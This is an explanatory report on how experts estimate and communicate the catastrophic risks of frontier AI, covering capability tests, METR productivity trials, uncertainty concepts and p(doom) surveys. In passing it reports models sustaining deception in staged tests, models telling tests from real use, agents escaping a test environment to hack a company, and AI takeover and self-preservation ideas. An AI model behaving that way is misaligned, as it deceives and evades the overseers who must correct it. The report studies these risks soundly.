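# How experts should express uncertainty about the risks of frontier AI

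## What is known and unknown about the risks of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, whereas older AI products did one job each. A model that was at the frontier in early 2025 is well behind it at the end of 2026, so any claim about frontier AI needs a date. Ministers, journalists and company boards regularly ask scientists how dangerous these systems are. The answers differ widely, partly because the scientists disagree and partly because much of what the answer depends on is unknown.

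The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The fears about malicious use include that a model could help people without specialist training make a biological weapon, and that criminals or states could use models to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders repair them. The main fear about malfunctions is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks are wider social harms, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's ability to think for themselves, that come from ordinary use on a huge scale. Any of these risks could in principle grow into an AI catastrophe, meaning a very large harm caused by AI, but none has so far.

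### What the evidence can and cannot show

The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues found solid data on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Much of the technical evidence comes from capability tests, in which researchers give a model set tasks and score the results. METR, a nonprofit that specialises in such tests, used five tasks over ten business days in September 2026 to examine whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research. METR (2026) stated that the work did not assess the model's alignment, roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend. A capability test can establish that a model is able to do something, but not whether it would do so unprompted, whether anyone would ask it to,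 or whether defences would hold.

Test scores can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index. A score that is too low is worse if the ability is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice.

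Some studies test people using a model rather than the model alone. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss a 2024 exercise at the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. This is reassuring about those teams and that model but, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, it leaves open whether the same people would later have thought of a deadlier weapon or another way to do great harm.

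Other researchers test for misbehaviour by putting a model in a situation where it could deceive someone or break a rule, and recording what it does. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites one study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and another in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Both results prove that the behaviour can occur, but the percentages apply only to the staged situations, and it would be a mistake to treat them as real-world rates. The nuclear simulations, for example, involved two rival powers in a setting modelled on 1958–1962, and could not show how far real leaders would defer to a model's advice.

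Evidence from real incidents avoids the problem of staging. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and scams and faked intimate images are well documented, although Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe such harms are remain scarce. But it is difficult to infer the risk of a very large incident from small ones. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem."

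The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe had been 10% in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The chance of getting through all four years without one would still have been 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If the yearly probability had been 1%, the chance would have been about 96%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. Even this comparison assumes that the risk stays constant while the systems change, which hardly anyone believes.

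The remaining kind of evidence is theory, meaning arguments about what a very capable system would do, based on how developers train models or on the goals and incentives such a system would have. Theory is the only kind of evidence that extends to the catastrophe itself, but none of the steps in the argument are tested. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, argues that "speculative" should not be a synonym for "wrong". Her example is Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before a scientific consensus formed. The example shows that a speculative argument can be right, but because it was picked in hindsight, it doesn't show how often such arguments are right.

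### How fast the evidence ages

Even good evidence about frontier AI goes out of date quickly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change. Two METR experiments on programmers show how this happens. They bear on catastrophic risk because AI companies use AI to write software, and the more this speeds them up, the less time everyone else has to react.

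Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large public software projects in question. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each. For each task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. The researchers then estimated the change in working time:

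$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Economists forecast a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

This careful trial had a surprising result and got a lot of attention. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it did not show that AI was useless in other settings, and that later models might well speed up the same people at the same work.

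METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the design no longer gave a reliable signal. The main reason was that more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the refusals worse, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

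| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so by themselves they do not settle whether AI helped. The larger problem is that a confidence interval accounts for chance in the random assignment of tasks, but not for people and tasks that never entered the trial. Here, the missing ones were probably those that AI helped most. METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger than the estimates, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much larger.

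The 19% slowdown is a sound measurement, but it applies to tools that programmers have since abandoned, so it can't be quoted as a fact about current AI. No equally clean number has replaced it, and later studies have had to measure other things. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. This result compares the two models and doesn't measure how much either one improves on working without AI.

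METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic up close. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports these redactions and adds that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. The best recent evidence is therefore partly secret, unlike the 2025 trial.

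The same caution applies to broad reviews. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but they drew on work published before December 2025, and several newer models have come out since then. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned at the United Nations in July 2026 that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it.

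### Words for different kinds of ignorance

"We don't know" can mean quite different things, and experts who use the phrase often talk past each other. A few terms help.

A *credence* is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain this afternoon is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. The informal term "p(doom)" refers to a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

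*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. No such set of forecasts exists for human extinction, so nobody can directly show that their forecasts of it are calibrated.

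*Aleatory uncertainty* comes from chance in a process whose workings are known, such as the roll of an ordinary die. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Lohn gives the example of a die of which you have seen only three faces. Turning it over would let you see the others, but you still could not predict the roll. Lohn holds that uncertainty about existential risk from AI comes more from ignorance than from chance, which seems hard to dispute given the state of the evidence.

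The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in 1921. In a situation of *risk*, people can attach well-founded probabilities to the outcomes, as an insurer does with house fires. In a situation of *uncertainty*, now usually called "Knightian uncertainty", they can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. For example, the claimant in the first lawsuit under a new law will win, lose or settle, but there are no earlier cases from which to estimate how likely each outcome is.

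Under *radical uncertainty*, a term that Carpenter and colleagues take from a 2020 book by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, some possible outcomes have not even occurred to anyone. A school-leaver choosing a career in 1985, for example, could not have assigned a probability to running a company's social media accounts. Carpenter and colleagues contrast frontier AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, the list of harms is itself incomplete, so an unknown share of the total probability belongs to outcomes that nobody has listed.

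Decision analysts use the term *deep uncertainty* when the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. A couple thinking of buying a house by the sea, for example, may disagree about what causes flooding, how likely a flood is, and how much the view is worth. Unlike Knight's term, deep uncertainty covers disagreement between people as well as gaps in each person's knowledge. For frontier AI, the right model, the probabilities, and the value of the outcomes are all unknown or disputed.

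*Epistemic modesty* means giving substantial weight to the judgement of other informed people, even when one's own reasoning leads to a different conclusion. Suppose a hiker reads the map as "turn left", but three equally experienced companions read it as "turn right". She is being modest if she seriously doubts her own reading.

People often confuse modesty with giving a low number. A credence of 0.1% that AI will cause human extinction this century amounts to 99.9% confidence that it will not. Being modest can mean raising or lowering an estimate, depending on where it starts. If equally informed colleagues say 20%, an expert at 1% should move up and one at 90% should move down.

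The same holds for doubt about one's own argument, even when no colleagues are involved. Suppose an expert's reasoning leads to a 0.01% chance of extinction, but the expert sees a one-in-ten chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case they would fall back on 5%. The overall credence is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%. This is some fifty times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. For an expert whose argument led to 95%, the same doubt would lower the estimate.

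## What probabilities do experts give, and why do they differ?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints his warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone this down for the press. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The public was already uneasy because in July OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

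"Could" is compatible with almost any probability, but other researchers soon gave numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, saw at least a 10% chance of AI leading to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). He said this in one of several videos that the nonprofit Palisade Research had collected from current and former employees of AI companies. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Anthropic's future chief executive Dario Amodei, described the risk in words, saying he saw "meaningful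 risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and argued that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He said he was not claiming precision, but wanted the figure to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI's future and safety remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. The 50% therefore reflects both how dangerous Irving thinks AI is and how little the field has settled, and a reader can't tell how much each contributes.

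These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Hubinger and Nanda gave lower bounds, so either of them could agree with Irving. Hubinger's figure also covers only ten years, while the other two don't specify a time period.

Prominent people in general disagree far more widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected figures for p(doom) as high as 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Amodei 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's models, said 10% to 20%, but also told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

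Lists like this one can't show what most researchers think, because journalists are more likely to quote someone who says 99.99% than someone who has never considered the question.

### What surveys and panels have found

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI research venues and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working email addresses. Half of those who answered the relevant question put the chance of human extinction, or of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more. Newspapers reported this as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised both the headlines and the survey. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* of October 2025 still listed the results as "coming soon".

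The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, used smaller groups in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the AI experts gave a 3% probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%.

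In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, polled the people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

The most recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to which the Forecasting Research Institute sends new questions every few months. The ninth set went out between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. Panel members gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

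| Study | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (not all answered this question) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no deadline, or 100 years in one version | about 5% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
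| Summit poll, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026, slow progress | AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026, rapid progress | AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

Answers within each group vary widely around the median. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of answers from experts and superforecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. At the summit, where nearly everyone works on these dangers, half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the lowest and highest were 5% and 95%. So a statement such as "experts say 5%" gives the middle of a very wide distribution, and perhaps few of the experts hold that view.

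### Different outcomes and different assumptions

The estimates in the table differ partly because people were answering different questions. Human extinction is a much narrower outcome than permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer have a say in what happens. One respondent to the summit poll put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that this need not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The poll question also didn't mention AI, so the 25% is not strictly a p(doom), because it includes nuclear war and everything else that could end or permanently subdue humanity.

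One person's probability can differ several-fold depending on the outcome in question. In the online discussion of the summit poll, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would kill around half of the people then alive, in expectation, and would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two percentages gives a roughly 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. A journalist could fairly quote this view as either "35%" or "9%", as long as they also stated the outcome.

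LEAP shows the same effect across a whole panel. Its members also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The claim that experts expect an AI disaster is therefore accurate only if it refers to the smaller event.

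Estimates sometimes differ because the outcome is vaguely defined. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds (three in this case, according to MIT Sloan) and can revise their views in between. A chart in Scribner's article shows their estimates of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030 if AI development continued on its current path: 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% from false information. LEAP's median expert gave only 1% to an AI catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. The roughly twentyfold gap probably arises because "catastrophic" in the Delphi study covered harms far smaller than the death of 800 million people, since it is hard to see how false information alone could kill that many.

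Assumptions about how fast AI will advance matter almost as much. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

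An expert who switches from expecting the slow scenario to expecting the rapid one would therefore raise their forecast for 2100 fivefold, without changing their mind about how AI does harm. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both explained the difference by saying that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

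To get one overall figure from these forecasts, a reader also needs to know how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier summary of the panel's views, has the average expert giving 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. If $r$ is the risk in that middle scenario, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is

$$0.28 \times 2\% + 0.23 \times 10\% + 0.49 \times r$$

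If $r$ is between 2% and 10%, the total is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is very rough, because it mixes medians with averages from different dates, and one reader of *Introducing LEAP* has argued that the summary misreports the experts' answers about the scenarios. But it suggests that the panel's typical expert is closer to the AI Impacts survey's 5% than to the summit's 25%.

Some of that remaining difference comes from who gets invited. One critic complained that the summit had drawn heavily on a single intellectual circle, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. People who think the danger is negligible rarely work on preventing it. The AI Impacts figures also depend on how the question is worded and who replies.

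### What happened when sceptics and worried experts talked

Differences between the questions don't fully explain why the estimates differ. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters forecast the same outcome, and the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. According to 80,000 Hours, both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and a long debate hardly brought them closer.

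The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, whom the Institute found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

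They forecast how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined this strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse in which the world population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
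| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but even this small shift had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap well either, because both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well.

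The Institute then tested whether the two sides disagreed because they expected different things in the near future. If so, events by 2030 should bring their estimates closer together. Participants looked for "cruxes", the questions whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. For each crux, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and how likely they would consider catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no".

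One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that an AI system could act autonomously in certain dangerous ways, including avoiding deactivation outside a controlled environment. For the pair of participants in the middle of the range, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

Some arithmetic helps to explain why even a good question does so little. Before the answer is known, a person's credence has to equal the average of the credences they would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The Institute gave the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would bring this person down to 6.2%, and a "no" would take them up to 29.7%:

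$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

A "yes" would change this person's estimate a lot, but they expect a "no", which would change it by less than five percentage points. By the Institute's measure, a question like this is only 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe. At least half of the participants in each group had a question at least this informative.

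More recent forecasts also suggest that low estimates of extinction risk don't come mainly from expecting slow progress in the near term. In spring 2026, LEAP's members forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters expected faster progress despite their low estimates of extinction. They also gave a higher chance than the experts to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

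The two groups did differ in 2023 in their views of the longer run. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing all humans would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Modest differences on each of these questions can produce a huge difference in the final probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and that people estimate the chance of each assuming the previous ones have happened. Someone who gives each a 70% chance arrives at 24%, while someone who gives each 20% arrives at 0.16%. These totals are close to the two groups' actual medians, although neither person is close to certain about any step.

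These differences stemmed from broader views of how the world works. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity improbable. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other species when more intelligent ones arrived. Many large mammals, for example, died out as humans spread across the continents. Nothing that happens before 2030 is likely to show which of these starting points is right. The concerned group also had more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. This is a serious obstacle to agreement because so much of the case for concern rests on theory.

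In the last row of the table, the groups' forecasts over a thousand years are 30% and 40%, much closer than the 0.12% and 20% they gave for the shorter period. But the thousand-year question covered more than extinction. It also counted a halving of the population or a fall in people's average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics may have moved so far because they expected AI to become dangerous later, because they found misery more plausible than extinction, or both. The result shows that they didn't regard AI as harmless, but not that they thought extinction was only a matter of time.

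The project was small, and the Institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how much experts in general disagree. But the project does rule out some easy explanations, because the participants were well informed, had a lot of time and understood each other, and their final probabilities still differed more than a hundredfold.

### How much do experts know about the arguments?

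Most AI researchers have spent less than 31 hours on the subject. In a 2025 study, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts which basic ideas in AI safety they knew. Only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Much of the case for expecting a loss of control depends on this idea. Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts.

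Some researchers might worry more if they read more, but the correlation could just as well arise because people who already worry about a danger tend to read about it. After 80 hours of study, the sceptics of 2023 could explain the concerned group's reasoning, but their median estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may account for some of the low estimates in broad surveys of researchers, but it can't account for those sceptics' estimates.

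Experts who give low estimates can still take the risk seriously. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, far more than knew the arguments in detail. Many of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One called a 1% risk "a high risk", and another saw no reason why policy should respond differently to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance.

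Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and about 3% named an existential threat. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this result as very different from the familiar alarm. But the result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can give a 5% chance to human extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

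More researchers now seem to want AI to slow down, whatever probability they would give. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% wanted to push ahead. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Wanting to slow or stop development is a stronger position than objecting to maximum speed, so the rise from four in ten may understate the change. But the two surveys asked different questions, perhaps of different kinds of people, and two news reports are weak evidence for a trend.

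## How much does the answer depend on how experts are asked?

Many of the figures quoted so far are survey answers from researchers who may never have estimated the risk of human extinction before. Their answers may partly reflect how the question was asked rather than what they believe, and one experiment suggests that this effect could be very large.

### Percentages and odds

The experiment grew out of the 2022 persuasion tournament. To compare the specialists with ordinary people, Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute put the same extinction questions to 912 college graduates, who gave answers close to those of the experts and superforecasters. The team then gave the same sample a different form, which listed about ten events of known probability, such as a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a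 newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when shown rare events and asked for "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The new form changed both the examples and the use of odds, so the result can't show which mattered more. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger described a further test in which the team cut the rarest events from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on it, probably meaning that the risk was as unlikely as anything they had been shown.

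Respondents may not have meant the original 2% literally either. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%.

Examples can also raise estimates and make them more accurate. During the same conversation, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger did not know whether examples help on average. The Institute had also not yet tried the new form on experts or superforecasters. They might well be harder to sway, since they are more used to probabilities and many already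 had views on the subject, but an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a great deal and still matter.

The format of a question also affects estimates of more familiar risks. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that people sometimes gave lower estimates when asked how many slopes or days out of 100 would see an avalanche than when asked for a percentage chance. There are many slopes to count, but *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) points out that a one-off event often has no suitable population of similar cases, even as a thought experiment, and recommends asking for the probability directly. An expert who writes "1 in 1,000" for human extinction isn't counting cases, which may be why the estimate changes so easily with the format of the question.

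Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that Karger's result undermines the survey's 5% median. She argues that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they too meant a tiny probability. As far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared only once, and even if others reproduce it, the lower answers need not be more reliable. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who haven't, when their numbers should be lower if reflection sharply reduced estimates.

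The argument about whole numbers seems weak because the college graduates in the experiment, who gave 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on the other, did more or less what Grace finds hard to imagine. The argument from reflection is better, although people who consider a risk negligible are unlikely to spend much time thinking about it. The experiment gives good reason to distrust numbers from people who are new to the question, but we can still only guess whether it applies to specialists.

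### Small changes in wording

Within the AI Impacts survey, wording made much less difference. Each respondent randomly received one of three versions of the extinction question. The basic version asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or comparable disempowerment. The second asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" doing so, and the third added a 100-year limit to the basic version. The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. Everyone also answered a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", again with a median of 5%.

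The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. People's preference for round numbers may also matter, because it means a slight shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%. But all of these versions asked for a probability in the ordinary way, so their agreement doesn't count against the result of Karger's experiment.

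The choice of average matters more than the choice of version. For the basic version, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could accurately report either figure, though the mean is more than three times the median.

Forecasts of *when* AI will reach some milestone are less reliable. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), half of the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year (the "fixed-years" framing), and the other half estimated the year by which it would reach a given probability ("fixed-probabilities"). Both framings should produce the same forecast, so someone who gives 2047 as the year by which the chance is 50% should also say 50% when asked about 2047. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the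 2016 survey, found that the framing changed the answers to all of its prediction questions, and that earlier research gave no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate.

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave very different dates for two milestones that sound nearly identical. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that they expected AI to match humans on all tasks by 2047 but not to be able to automate all human labour until 2116. Jobs are made up of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify, and the post concludes that the experts weren't thinking carefully. Grace acknowledges that experts' predictions are often inconsistent between framings, which is why she keeps every framing in the survey. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

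### Who replies

Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the basic AI Impacts question. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the kind of people who attend such events. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered bands instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the audience.

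Critics of AI Impacts, several of whom spoke to Scientific American, suspect a milder form of the same problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer, partly because some required respondents to assume that machines will one day be able to outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most such emails. She guessed that people who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard, and complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others objected to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with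 limited resources and counts AI among the gravest threats to humanity.

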